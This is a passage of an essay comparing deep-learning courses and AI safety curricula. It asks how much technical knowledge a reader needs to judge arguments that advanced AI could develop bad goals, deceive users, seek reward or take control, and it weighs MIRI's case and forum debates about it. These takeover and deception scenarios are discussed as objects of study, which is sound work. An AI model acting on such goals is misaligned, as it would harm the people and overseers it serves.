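| 3Blue1Brown, *Neural Networks* | 2024 | Very little, except in the calculus lesson | Nine lessons | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Ananthaswamy, *Why Machines Learn* | 2024 | School algebra and calculus, some probability | One book | Nothing | Not a main topic | Not a main topic |
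| *Practical Deep Learning* | 2022 | A year of coding, school mathematics | About 13.5 hours | Image and text models, a training loop | Adapts an existing one | Not listed |
| Karpathy, *Zero to Hero* | Still in progress | Solid Python, derivatives | About 14.5 hours of video | Backpropagation, a small GPT, a tokenizer | Yes | No lecture |
| Karpathy, *microgpt* | 2026 | Python, some calculus | 200 lines and a guide | A GPT that invents names | Yes | One paragraph |
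| Nielsen, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* | Withdrawn, 2026 | Some programming and calculus | One online book | A digit reader | No | No |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, *Deep Learning* | 2016 | Programming or university study | 800 pages | No set project | No | No RLHF |
| Prince, *Understanding Deep Learning* | 2023, online files 2026 | Basic applied mathematics | 544 pages | Simple versions of models | Yes | An introduction |
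| Stanford, CS336 | Spring 2026 | Python, PyTorch, university mathematics, machine learning | 19 sessions of 80 minutes, five assignments | A language model and its training system | Yes | RLHF, and RL on mathematics problems |

As the last column shows, none of these introductions teaches reinforcement learning on long tasks in any depth, although it is the stage of training that matters most to the dispute about reward and goals. CS336 comes closest. In its fifth assignment, students use reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. Judging by the lecture titles, the course's coverage hasn't grown with the industry's use of the method. Stanford (2025) listed one lecture on RLHF and two more on reinforcement learning. The 2026 schedule has one on RLHF and one on RL with checkable answers, followed by one on models that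 handle images and other media. Both schedules label this part of the course "alignment", but that doesn't mean that it covers the risk arguments.

Specialised material fills some of the gap. The spring 2026 course from the PEARLS Lab (2026) has lectures on reinforcement learning for language agents. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun's 2016 comparison of machine learning to a cake, in which learning to predict raw data is the cake itself, learning from labelled examples is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. It adds that reinforcement learning may take a larger share of the computation for agents than this comparison suggests. Most general introductions still spend roughly the most time on predicting raw data, less on labelled examples and the least on reinforcement learning.

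### Karpathy's course, step by step

Each lecture in *Zero to Hero* builds on the one before, so the course shows well what a person learns from making a model. In the first lecture the learner writes a program that does backpropagation. The guide to *microgpt* has a small example of what such a program computes. Suppose

L = a × b + a

with a = 2 and b = 3, so that L is 8. The number a affects L in two ways. Through the product, L changes three times as fast as a, because b is 3, and through the second term it changes at the same rate as a. The gradient for a is therefore 3 + 1 = 4, and raising a by 0.001 raises L by about 0.004. The gradient for b is 2. Backpropagation multiplies the rates of change along each path to the result and adds up the paths. The learner can see that the loss is the only thing in this procedure that carries any information about what the makers want.

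The second lecture produces a first language model, which takes one letter and predicts the next. The training data can be as simple as the list of about 32,000 first names that Karpathy reuses in *microgpt*. The 26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name make 27 tokens. A model that gives every token the same probability, 1/27, has a loss of about 3.3. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each letter follows each other letter in the data, so the loss and the data completely determine the best predictions. A programmer could get the same probabilities by counting pairs of letters, without a neural network.

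That stops being true in the third lecture, when the learner builds a network that reads several letters at once. There are about 209 billion possible strings of eight letters, and a list of 32,000 names contains almost none of them, but the network still gives a prediction for every one. In the same lecture, Karpathy teaches learners to hold back some of the data and compare the loss on it with the loss on the rest, which shows whether the network has learned patterns or only memorised examples.

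The next two lectures are the hardest, and matter least to someone who only wants to judge the risk arguments. Learners inspect the numbers inside the network during training, see how poorly scaled values can stop it from learning, and add a step that rescales them. Then they work out all the gradients by hand, which Karpathy says prepares people to debug networks and invent new ones. The sixth lecture is shorter and covers a deeper network that combines letters in a tree. It gives a fair impression of the daily work of building networks, much of which is reading documentation and keeping track of the shapes of tables of numbers.

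In the seventh lecture, the learner builds a GPT-style transformer. The eighth covers the tokenizer, a separate program that cuts text into tokens and has its own training data and its own algorithm. Karpathy traces many odd behaviours of language models to it. For example, a model that receives a whole word as one token gets no direct information about how the word is spelled. Someone who knows this will be slower to treat a strange mistake as evidence about a model's intelligence or motives.

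*microgpt* puts most of this into a single file that runs on a laptop in about a minute. The network has 4,192 parameters. Over 1,000 steps its loss falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37, so the typical probability it gives to the right next letter rises from about 4% to about 9%. It then generates new names such as "karia" and "vialan". These mostly avoid three consonants in a row, as real names do, although nobody gave the network that rule.

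Karpathy claims that whoever understands these 200 lines understands the algorithmic essence of ChatGPT. He lists what a commercial model adds, including trillions of tokens of data, far more parameters, and the later stages of training. He says that training on example conversations changes only the documents, not the algorithm, and that reinforcement learning amounts to training on documents that the model wrote itself, with a score for each. This describes the code fairly. But he goes beyond the code when he says that ChatGPT sometimes states falsehoods because the model has no concept of truth and only knows which sequences are plausible. The code shows that the training procedure contains no concept of truth, but not what a network with hundreds of billions of parameters has come to represent in order to predict well. Similarly, the formula for reinforcement learning can't show whether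 a model has come to care about reward. Learners who have just built a small model are probably the most likely to miss this difference between the training procedure and what a model learns, because they do know how the program works.

### Practice first or mathematics first

Howard and Karpathy teach in opposite orders, and other teachers disagree about which is better. Machine Learning Mastery's *Practical Deep Learning for Coders (Review)* argues for Howard's order, on the grounds that learning the linear algebra, calculus and optimisation first can take years and that most of this theory won't help a person get good results quickly. Nielsen's *What this book is about* instead recommends a solid understanding of core principles. Much of the evidence for either order consists of testimonials. Howard quotes Isaac Dimitrovsky, who had played with machine learning for a couple of years without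 really understanding it until he took the course, and who then won an international contest for scoring joint damage in medical images. His win is impressive, but it doesn't show how he would have done if he had studied the mathematics first.

These teachers mostly want their students to get good results with a network. Someone who wants to judge claims about AI risk needs to know what training does and what it doesn't determine. Karpathy's course covers this in the first few hours, so his order seems better for them if they can already program. For someone who can't, the 3Blue1Brown lessons present much the same ideas in pictures. A reader who would abandon a course at the first derivative will still learn more from Howard's.

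Teachers also differ about whether textbooks from before the transformer are still useful to beginners. A similar question came up before transformers existed, when Nielsen announced his first chapter and a commenter told him that sum-product networks, another kind of layered model, had already overtaken deep learning. Nielsen replied, under *Neural Networks and Deep Learning first chapter goes live*, that fashionable techniques were bound to change but that people who had mastered core ideas such as backpropagation would be able to keep up. He has turned out to be right. Few people now learn about sum-product networks, and every transformer is trained with backpropagation. One practitioner's guide to neural networks still recommends Nielsen's book, after one that builds networks with only a basic numerical library, because its writer learned the value of first principles in graduate school.

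An old textbook is still a sound way to learn gradient descent and backpropagation, but it's a poor guide to how today's models work. It's also out of date on generalisation, because later experiments changed what researchers believed. A recent textbook is a better choice for a beginner who has time for only one.

### What a reader can check at each level

A few hours of video teach enough to test claims that treat an AI system as an ordinary program. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, a commentator may say that its developers programmed it to do so, or that they could find the faulty line and delete it. Someone who has watched a network learn to read digits knows that there is no such line. This knowledge also weakens some arguments for AI risk, such as those that imagine a machine following a badly worded list of human values. Viewers can't go much further, and must take much of how the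 method scales up on trust.

Building a small model lets a person examine claims such as "the model was trained to do X, so it wants X". The letter-pair model and the longer-context network have the same kind of loss and the same data, but these determine what the model should do in every case only for the letter-pair model. A learner who has seen this will want to know how a claimed goal follows from the training, and whether the model is now in a situation like those it was trained on. The same questions apply to reassuring claims. A low loss on helpful conversations doesn't guarantee that a model will be helpful in situations unlike any in the data.

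A textbook makes it possible to work out some inductive biases exactly. The toy network with output w times x plus b, trained from w = 1 and b = 0 on one example with input 2 and target 6, is simple enough for this. The gradient for w is the gradient for b multiplied by the input, which is 2. Each step therefore changes w by twice as much as b, so training can only reach values of the form

w = 1 + 2t, b = t

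The loss is zero when 2(1 + 2t) + t = 6, which gives t = 0.8, w = 2.6 and b = 0.8. Of all the pairs that fit the example, this one is closest to the starting point. In every linear model, gradient descent on a squared error with small enough steps converges to the parameters closest to the starting point among those that minimize the loss.

Suppose a programmer instead writes the network as w times x plus 10c, and starts from w = 1 and c = 0. The data, the loss, the starting line and the set of lines the network can represent are all the same as before. But c now has a gradient five times as large as w's, and training ends at about w = 1.08 and c = 0.38. For an input of 10, the first version gives 26.8 and the second gives about 14.6. So a claim that training will find a certain kind of solution has to consider how the network represents solutions, not only which solutions exist or how natural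 they look to a person.

Textbook readers can also catch some mistakes about model size. Researchers found that the error on new data often gets worse as a network approaches the size at which it can just fit its training data, and then improves again as the network grows past it. This pattern, called double descent, is evidence against the claim that a model with more parameters than training examples can only memorise them and will do badly on anything new. Endemann (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning*, highlights it as one of the newer topics in Prince's book. But these experiments mostly measure error on new data of the same kind as the training data, while most arguments about AI risk concern a system in circumstances unlike its training. Double descent therefore doesn't show that AI systems will generalise as their makers intend.

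The Stanford course nearly prepares a person to evaluate, and sometimes repeat, the experiments behind these claims. It takes ten weeks, while the researcher Neel Nanda advises spending no more than a month on the basics. The course therefore suits people who plan to do research better than those who want an informed opinion.

### How more capable systems would behave

A person can't learn from this material how systems much more capable than today's would behave. In the third CS336 assignment, students fit a scaling law, an equation for forecasting a large model's loss from the losses of smaller ones. A student can forecast the loss quite accurately and still have no idea whether the larger model would deceive its users. The forecast covers only the loss in pretraining, and later stages of training can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

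Experiments at home don't close this gap either, because a network that generates first names doesn't form plans that it could conceal. Training a leading model takes thousands of processors running for months, as Karpathy points out, and the laboratories decide who may examine a model before its release. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research could test intermediate versions of o3 for reward-seeking, but a graduate of any of these courses would have to rely on what those researchers published.

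## The case that the arguments can be judged without deep learning

If no course can show how a much more capable system would behave, a newcomer may reasonably ask why they should take one before reading about AI risk. Some of the people most worried about AI think it isn't necessary. In their view, the argument for catastrophe is about capable agents and their goals, and it holds however engineers build those agents. If they are right, a reader could judge the argument as they would one in history or economics, and study neural networks afterwards or not at all.

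### Yudkowsky and Soares's position

The best-known version of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book for general readers by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. According to MIRI (2025), it mainly did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe until about 2022, and has since turned to warning about the race to build such AI.

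Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superhuman system would pursue goals, and that its training would not give it the goals its makers had in mind. Like Turner, they compare training with evolution, citing people's taste for artificial sweeteners and use of contraception as unintended results of evolution. They argue that very few of the goals the system might end up with would leave room for human beings, and that a system able to outthink humanity would achieve its goals. The main technical fact a reader needs is that developers grow a network through training rather than write it line by line.

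Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, wrote in an Effective Altruism Forum thread about MIRI's 2025 fundraiser that the argument doesn't depend on the technology. As he understands it, Yudkowsky has always been fairly agnostic about how people would build a powerful AI system. Sabien says any system able to end wars or greatly extend human life would have to act competently in the world, which includes persuading people. He thinks it would be easier "by many orders of magnitude" to make such a system that doesn't care about human flourishing than one that does. For him, the argument depends on how powerful the system is and how precisely its makers can set its goals.

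The main alternative to deep learning was symbolic AI, in which programmers write out the rules and concepts by hand. Sabien says the choice between the two was never central to MIRI's view, and that deep learning makes a hard problem worse. Yudkowsky had argued that alignment would be difficult even if builders understood every part of the machine, which today's builders don't.

The two methods differ in more than how well people understand the result, which weakens this argument. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which a hand-written machine would not have done. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for *Asterisk* magazine, thinks this gives them human values and ways of thinking. Sabien replies that the book and its online supplement answer this objection. Even if the original argument doesn't depend on facts about deep learning, the claim that deep learning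 makes alignment harder depends on whether pretraining gives a model something like human values or only the ability to imitate people who have them, which is a factual question about training.

Sabien also repeats Yudkowsky's comparison with Stockfish, a leading chess program. Nobody can predict the moves Stockfish will make against a human player, but anyone can predict that it will win. In the same way, Yudkowsky could be wrong about which technology would succeed and right about how things end. The comparison supports the claim that the stronger player wins. But people can predict the result because Stockfish's programmers built it to win, in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Anyone making the argument about AI also has to prove that a future system would be playing against us. Chess also gives both sides the same pieces, and a grandmaster would probably beat Stockfish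 if it started without its queen.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's technical knowledge

Several people in the same thread, *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, doubted that Yudkowsky could set the technology aside so easily. The harshest, a commenter named Yarrow, said that Yudkowsky has no training or research experience in deep learning and that some experts think he gets basic points wrong. Yarrow's better objection was that if Yudkowsky claims deep learning is almost certain to cause human extinction, he has to explain what makes it so dangerous, which Yarrow called "the whole ballgame".

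Sabien answered that you can usually find someone with credentials who will say almost anything, so people who want to defer to experts should look at the balance of opinion. He thinks the experts are fairly evenly split, and mentions that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, doesn't dismiss Yudkowsky. Yarrow replied that Hinton shares the general worry but has not, as far as Yarrow knows, vouched for Yudkowsky's knowledge of deep learning. That distinction is fair, but neither of them worked through a particular technical mistake, so the exchange gives an outsider little to check.

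Yarrow also gave an unreliable account of the history, claiming that Yudkowsky still favoured symbolic AI in about 2015 or 2016 and later changed his mind without explanation. Another commenter quoted a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky had already rejected the traditional hand-coded approach. In January 2026 Yarrow added a note to the thread admitting to having misremembered important details. Collier, who is more careful, writes that Yudkowsky was sceptical of neural networks for years and has admitted that this was a mistake, but that the technology has changed completely since 2008 while his conclusions have stayed the same. She thinks this shows that he doesn't learn from evidence, whereas Sabien thinks the conclusions should be expected to stay the same because the argument never depended on the technology.

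The most useful objection came from someone else in the thread, who accepted that very advanced AI could be hard to make safe but pointed out that the book makes a much narrower claim, that everyone will die. An unsafe system might do less harm. It might defeat humanity and then make a deal with it, or it might care about nothing and so remain a tool. The commenter thought that ruling out these possibilities would take details of how AI systems work. Sabien denied that he was defending a weaker claim than the book's. He added that MIRI's predictions of deception, hacking and brittle proxies (goals that match the intended ones only in familiar conditions) are coming true. If so, that is real support for the argument, but checking it requires following experiments like those on o3, which takes some knowledge of training.

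Other critics object, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on parables and analogies for support. One of the book's three parts is entirely a story about a fictional AI system named Sable. The critics take the book's central thesis to be that systems trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours. If they are right, the thesis is about training, and a parable can't establish it, because a parable can show how something might happen but not how often it would.

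### An argument from 1879

People were making arguments of this kind long before there were computers. *AI Doomerism in 1879* (Gross, 2025) reprints a chapter by the novelist George Eliot whose narrator, Theophrastus, has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the bad ones. He imagines later machines that reason, repair themselves and reproduce, until natural selection drives people "altogether out of the field". His friend Trost objects that machines depend on people to build and feed them. When this doesn't persuade Theophrastus, Trost says he would see things differently if he had "once understood the action of any delicate machine". Theophrastus replies that his feeble understanding puts him closer to the average person, which may help him imagine being replaced. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) finds the idea of machines making machines even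 earlier, in Benjamin Disraeli's 1844 novel *Coningsby*.

In the LessWrong discussion of *AI Doomerism in 1879*, a sceptic called Matthew considered only people who think catastrophe is more likely than not, since it takes little evidence to show that it's possible. He argued that if their core reasons were available in the nineteenth century, their disagreement with critics is probably not about technical facts of deep learning, and the two sides should discuss the underlying intuitions instead. Another commenter answered that the main arguments were never claimed to be rooted in deep learning. They are mostly attempts to make intuitions about agency, intelligence and goals rigorous, and many of them are older than the technology.

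Both commenters treat the arguments as independent of deep learning. The defender thinks an argument can be rigorous without being about any particular technology, but Matthew suspects that without the technical claims, little is left except an instinctive dislike of mechanical minds.

Eliot's chapter doesn't quite support either of them, because her machines have no goals. One of them sends a powerful current into another "entirely without animosity", and people die out because the machines do everything better and human abilities waste away. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument centres on people trying and failing to give a machine good goals, which doesn't happen in the chapter. A reader in 1879 could have learned much of Grace's third claim from it, that such systems could take control, but almost nothing of her second, that their goals would be bad. Theophrastus also says that nobody holds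 the ideas he describes, so he is presenting a possibility at most.

Other replies tried to separate the old part of the argument from the new. One commenter compared Eliot with Leonardo da Vinci, who believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics. The Wright brothers' confidence in their aeroplane could still have depended on technical details. Another commenter thought that arguments a person could have understood in the nineteenth century justify a probability of catastrophe above 5%, but not above 50%, and certainly not above 90%. This commenter thought technical facts about machine learning could move the figure to either side of 50%.

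Some arithmetic shows how much these facts would have to do. Matthew described an imaginary person who starts at 5% on abstract grounds and reaches 95% after seeing deep learning develop. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by

19 × 19 = 361

This person's evidence must therefore be 361 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Getting from 5% to 50% takes a factor of 19. Matthew said such a person's concern would come mainly from deep learning, and he thought MIRI's position was broadly similar. He pointed to the prediction in the book's publicity that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques".

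Garrett Baker, another commenter, replied that people can become much more worried without learning anything technical. The probability of a catastrophe soon is the probability that advanced AI arrives soon, multiplied by the probability that it leads to catastrophe if it does. Suppose someone has always put the second probability at 80%. If fast progress on standard tests raises the first from 5% to 60%, the product rises from 4% to 48%. Matthew answered that an earlier arrival isn't in itself a reason to expect a bad result, unless the quick route is also more dangerous. Baker's arithmetic is right, but it doesn't explain the 80%, which is the number Yudkowsky's critics dispute.

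One person in the discussion went further and compared facts about today's AI systems to facts about beetle neurons. Someone could learn a little from beetle neurons about whether a modern government will care about its citizens, but very inefficiently. The comparison is reasonable if future systems will be that different from current ones. It doesn't help much in defending the book, because the book's prediction is about systems built with roughly current techniques, so facts about those techniques are relevant.

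### Steinhardt's two approaches

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, gives a more moderate reason for taking the abstract arguments seriously. In his 2022 essay *More Is Different for AI*, he describes two ways of thinking about the risks. The engineering approach is to start from present systems and look for problems that already exist or are likely to get worse. The philosophy approach is to reason about very advanced systems, often through thought experiments that would be implausible for present ones. He came from the engineering side, but he thinks most machine-learning researchers underrate the philosophy approach.

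His reason is that a large enough change in quantity can produce a new kind of behaviour. A small piece of uranium does nothing remarkable, but enough of it packed closely together starts a chain reaction. Similarly, the language model GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had specifically trained it to do so and smaller models had barely shown the ability. Extrapolating from earlier systems would have given little warning of this, so Steinhardt concludes that the engineering approach isn't enough by itself.

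Changes like this don't require a sudden jump in the network's underlying skill. Suppose a task has 20 steps. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole task in about 1% of attempts. With 95% accuracy per step, it succeeds in about 36% of attempts, and with 99%, about 82%. Someone who counted only completed tasks would see almost no successes at first and a very capable agent not much later.

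Steinhardt's argument is a good reason to doubt that a course on present systems covers everything worth knowing about the risk. But it doesn't make the technical knowledge unnecessary, since he also thinks that findings from present systems often carry over surprisingly well to later ones. It also doesn't show whether to study the technical material or the risk arguments first. The two approaches have moved closer together since he wrote. In 2022, a model that worked out how its trainers were scoring it was mostly a thought experiment, but researchers can now measure this behaviour during training.

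### The basic case, premise by premise

A reader can judge much of the first of Grace's three claims, that superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed, without technical study, because it rests mainly on economics. Most people who have hired a builder would rather have one who gets the job done than one who needs instructions for every step, and companies buy software for similar reasons. The same experience supports Grace's point that a useful agent needn't want to control everything, because nobody wants a builder who would do anything to finish the job. A reader needs to know about training only to judge Grace's other argument for the claim, that training produces goal-directed systems nobody asked for.

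The second claim, that the goals will be bad, combines two questions. One is how close a system's goals have to be to ours for people to be safe, which is mostly a matter of ethics and politics. Barnett, in comments on LessWrong, points out that "aligned" sometimes means sharing a person's values exactly and sometimes only behaving acceptably. Most people behave acceptably without sharing their neighbours' goals, partly because laws punish bad behaviour, and Barnett thinks the same could be true of an AI system. If acceptable behaviour is enough, developers have a much larger target than the one Sabien describes. Readers can follow this argument without understanding gradient descent, and can also ask whether laws would still restrain a system that could defeat the police.

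The other question is what goals training produces, and a reader does need facts about training to answer it. Sabien's claim about orders of magnitude compares how easy it is to make systems of each kind. If it only means that far more of the possible systems are uncaring, it doesn't show that developers will fail to make a caring one, because training doesn't pick a system at random, as the toy network showed. An accurate method could make caring systems easy to produce even if they are a tiny fraction of the possible systems.

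This doesn't mean that the reader has to know how to build a network. One commenter under *AI Doomerism in 1879* said that if someone warned them of a flood, they would care less about whether that person knew hydrodynamics than about where the water was coming from and how the land lay. The kind of goal that training tends to instil is like the direction of the water, while the details of attention are closer to hydrodynamics. An argument can therefore depend on what training does without depending on the network's architecture. But researchers find out what training does through experiments, and a reader who can't follow those has to take someone's word for the results.

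Judging Grace's third claim, that a far more capable system with bad goals could take control, requires some history, politics and strategy, but no economics and little knowledge of training. The relevant facts about computers, such as that a company can run many copies of one trained model, take a sentence to explain. The objections are just as accessible. Barnett notes that a person who works at an honest job is also seeking power, in the form of money, so even if instrumental convergence holds in this general sense, it doesn't follow that agents would steal or conquer to get resources. He also complains that "superintelligence" covers everything from a somewhat better chatbot to a computer with the power of an entire gas planet. The claim that nobody could stop such a system is much more plausible for the computer than for the chatbot.

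A reader who has never studied deep learning can therefore form a reasonable view of the first and third claims and of half the second. To see what this does to the overall verdict, suppose such a reader gives the first claim a probability of 90%, and the third 80% if the other two are true. These figures are only for illustration. The probability of all three is then

0.9 × 0.8 × p = 0.72p

where p is the probability of the second claim if the first is true. If p is 5%, the result is about 4%. If p is 95%, it is about 68%. The non-technical parts of the argument are enough to show that a catastrophe is possible and that the possibility deserves attention, but they can't show that it's probable.

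The possibility of danger may be enough to justify some decisions. Sabien finds it strange that critics of a powerful new technology have to prove that it's dangerous, when its developers don't have to prove that it's a good idea. He also finds the disagreement among experts alarming, because nuclear physicists don't disagree wildly about what will happen inside a reactor. The disagreement shows how poorly anyone understands these systems, though not which side is right. Someone who agrees with Sabien about the burden of proof could support strict limits on AI development after reading only the abstract argument, without deciding whether the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is true.

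## Courses that teach both, and how much technical knowledge they ask for

Many AI safety courses teach a limited amount of machine learning, chosen to prepare students for later parts of the course, alongside the risk arguments. The amount varies a lot. One reading group offers two hours of video and expects most people to skip it, while a summer programme for students spent five of its ten weeks on machine learning before it reached safety.

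### Two hours of video

MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group, runs an eight-week reading group with no formal prerequisites. People who want some background first can take an optional Week 0, *Introduction to Machine Learning*. By the end, they should be able to explain at a high level how neural network training works and describe the basic architecture of a transformer. The first six chapters of the 3Blue1Brown lessons, about two hours of video, are enough for both. MAIA also lists longer material, including a 150-minute lecture by Karpathy, but its goal is "conceptual understanding rather than hands-on expertise".

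In the other weeks of MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), participants have a session on trends in AI progress, then spend one week on RLHF and on scores that fail to capture what developers want, and another on deception and on goals that generalise wrongly. They then cover instrumental convergence, power-seeking and threats such as bioterrorism. In terms of Grace's three claims, they spend two weeks on whether an AI system's goals would be bad before they ask whether it could take control.

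The Week 0 videos don't cover reinforcement learning, so participants first learn about it in the same week as the argument that it can go wrong. Some might object that newcomers will fit their understanding of the technology to a conclusion they have already read. The advantage is that people learn the idea when they have a use for it.

AI Safety UCI, a student group at the University of California, Irvine, gives the background even less time. It introduces both machine learning and AI safety in its first session, although it describes its programme as a first step towards a career in technical research.

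### A chapter on the technology

In the Center for AI Safety textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks calls understanding the technology essential, but he opens with a chapter on catastrophic risks and explains how AI works in the second. The opening scenarios are meant to give readers a more concrete picture of the risks. The chapter on AI is non-mathematical and supplies the "necessary foundations" for the discussion of safety that follows. Hendrycks's free online version reverses the order, starting with what AI can do and what drives its progress, then turning to the risks and governance.

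The course that goes with the book assumes no technical knowledge. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* adds that a full understanding of the risks takes knowledge from several disciplines, only one of which is machine learning. This fits with how much of Grace's argument is about economics, politics and strategy.

*AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) is a second free textbook, written for the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). Grey, Segerie and colleagues wrote it more to fix reading lists than to address prerequisites. On Manifund, a site where projects raise money, they complain that courses rely on a patchwork of blog posts and papers that differ in technical depth and style. A newcomer may find one reading too easy and the next impossible. They add that each person then spends hours piecing together the same understanding.

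CeSIA says its *AI Safety ATLAS* offers paths from fundamentals to advanced topics for every skill level. Courses in Paris, Vancouver and Brazil use it. According to CeSIA, participants usually have to attend at least 80% of the sessions, read the book, join in the discussions and submit a final project to earn a certificate.

### Machine learning as a search

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk and forecasting, wrote an essay for general readers, "Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning", and put the technical background on a separate page for those who wanted it. That page, *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, describes machine learning as a search over computer programs. A programmer who is bad at tic-tac-toe can't write down a winning strategy, but could in principle list every possible strategy, play them all against each other and keep the one that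 wins most often.

Cotra breaks this down into four ingredients: a set of candidate programs, some training data, a measure of performance, and a method of searching through the candidates. In deep learning, each setting of a network's parameters is one candidate, and gradient descent is the search method. Her example is a network with three inputs, two numbers in the middle and two outputs. It has 3 × 2 parameters in the first layer and 2 × 2 in the second, for a total of ten.

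Testing every candidate is impractical even for this network. If each parameter could take only ten values, there would be

10¹⁰ = 10 billion

candidates, and Karpathy's tiny name generator, with 4,192 parameters, would have 10⁴¹⁹² of them. A cheaper method is to start from one candidate, try some small random changes and keep the best. With billions of parameters this also becomes too expensive, because so few random changes help. Gradient descent calculates a useful change instead of guessing one.

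Cotra took this vocabulary from learning theory because she found it helpful for explaining alignment. If training is a search for a program that scores well, a reader may wonder what else the program does. But the word "search" can also suggest that training looks through the whole list and picks from it, whereas the toy network followed a single path from its starting point. Cotra explains that the search is local, but a reader who remembers only the slogan may forget this.

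Her remarks about what AI could do are now much more dated than her explanation of training. In August 2021 she could still write that AI systems were superhuman only at narrow tasks, such as playing Go and predicting how proteins fold.

### Courses for people with a technical background

BlueDot Impact runs some of the best-known courses in the field and says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. Its *Technical AI Safety* course is free and takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. The course is for researchers, engineers and people early in their careers. It covers RLHF, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained network), tests of dangerous behaviour, and ways of controlling systems that may be misaligned.

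The course requires little technical knowledge. Applicants should know the basics of how developers train language models, that progress depends on data, algorithms and computing power, and that "the reward function for neural networks is optimized through gradient descent". BlueDot Impact says that its two-hour introduction provides enough background. BlueDot also strongly recommends taking its AI strategy course first, so that people see how technical work fits into the wider effort.

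The requirement about the reward function could mislead a beginner. To a mathematician, optimising a function means finding the inputs that give it the best value, but someone new to the subject could easily think that gradient descent changes the reward function rather than the network's parameters.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a much deeper course. It runs full-time for five weeks in London and is for people who want technical jobs in AI safety. After an optional first week on neural networks, participants spend a week each on transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, and testing language models, then a final week on projects. ARENA says it isn't a true entry-level programme. It selects participants through a coding test and interviews, and looks for good Python skills and a likelihood of working on safety rather than on AI in general. It received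 571 applications for the summer of 2026, and 26 people finished.

ARENA spends a week on reinforcement learning, the biggest gap in the general courses. Participants guessed that they would have needed 3.3 weeks to learn that week's material on their own, more than for any other week. But no week is about whether the arguments for AI risk are sound. ARENA advertises mainly where people already know something about AI safety, so most participants have probably met those arguments before they apply. In 2023, one of its three goals was to help people form their own views about different approaches to alignment, but the four criteria it used to judge its 2026 programme concern recruitment, skills, community and careers.

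People who can't leave a job for five weeks can take a part-time course instead, such as the 14-week one described in TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*.

### A month of basics, then projects

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks future researchers should prepare far less than most do. In advice last updated in September 2025, he recommends learning the bare minimum as quickly as possible and picking up the rest by doing research.

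The first stage lasts a month at most. Learners write a simple transformer from scratch and practise a few standard techniques until they can code them for a small model. In one exercise, the learner has a chatbot write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through GPT-2 and records the numbers a middle layer produces. Subtracting the sad average from the happy average gives a list of numbers called a steering vector. The learner adds this vector to the network's numbers while GPT-2 writes, then asks another model to rate whether the text is happier.

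Nanda suggests spending the next two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, with at least an hour after each one to work out what went wrong. He advises trying another approach after two hours of learning nothing, and says it's fine to pick another problem after two or three dead ends. Later projects run in sprints of one to two weeks, and after each sprint the default is to drop the project unless it looks really promising. Sprints that go well lead to longer projects. Nanda favours breadth over depth at this point because beginners otherwise get stuck on their first ambitious idea.

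He thinks long preparation is a mistake for several reasons. People can't tell in advance which knowledge they will need, but once they start a project they soon find out what they are missing and why it matters. Some skills also take much longer to learn than others. An experimenter can find out within minutes whether a piece of code works, but may need months to find out whether a research question was worth asking, so it makes sense to practise the quick skills first. Finally, the field has fads, so someone who reads for half a year may become an expert in a technique that researchers are abandoning.

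Nanda himself says this advice is for people who want to do research. When a recent graduate asked how long to spend comparing research areas before learning the basics, he answered that a weekend project would be more educational than a lot of reading. He added that this was less true for someone whose priority was to think deeply about how research might reduce the risk. A reader who only wants to judge the risk arguments is in much the same position. Making GPT-2 more cheerful is a good way to find out whether one enjoys interpretability, but it provides little evidence about what goals training will instil in a far more capable system.

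Nanda assumes that people start the month with basic Python and introductory machine learning. An earlier list of prerequisites by Nanda and Smith also includes linear algebra, probability and calculus, but they say that people "wildly overestimate" the skills required, and they consider Howard's fast.ai course a fair bit more work than necessary. Someone who last did mathematics at school would probably need much longer than a month.

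### The case for a longer preparation

In 2022 the Center for AI Safety ran ML Safety Scholars, a ten-week online programme mostly for undergraduates. Students spent two weeks on machine learning, three on deep learning and three on safety, and could then do a project. Woodside, who managed the programme, writes in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that deep learning matters for every kind of AI safety research, including conceptual work. All three taught parts included programming assignments, because people often think they understand something until they have to implement it.

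The deep learning material was so hard that students spent about two weeks on safety instead of three. Woodside, who advocates thorough preparation, would now drop the general machine learning and give more time to both deep learning and safety.

The best argument for a doctorate is that it helps students acquire the skills that take longest to learn, and much of that argument comes from Nanda. He thinks that choosing good problems takes a lot of experience and that a good mentor speeds this up enormously. He calls academia dysfunctional but thinks its apprenticeship system works for a reason. A doctoral student gets several years of supervision, which a weekend project can't provide. Nanda prefers a shorter mentoring programme called MATS as a way in, and says that people new to interpretability often publish at a top conference within a few months there. He is a mentor at MATS himself,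 and the people he supervises were selected competitively.

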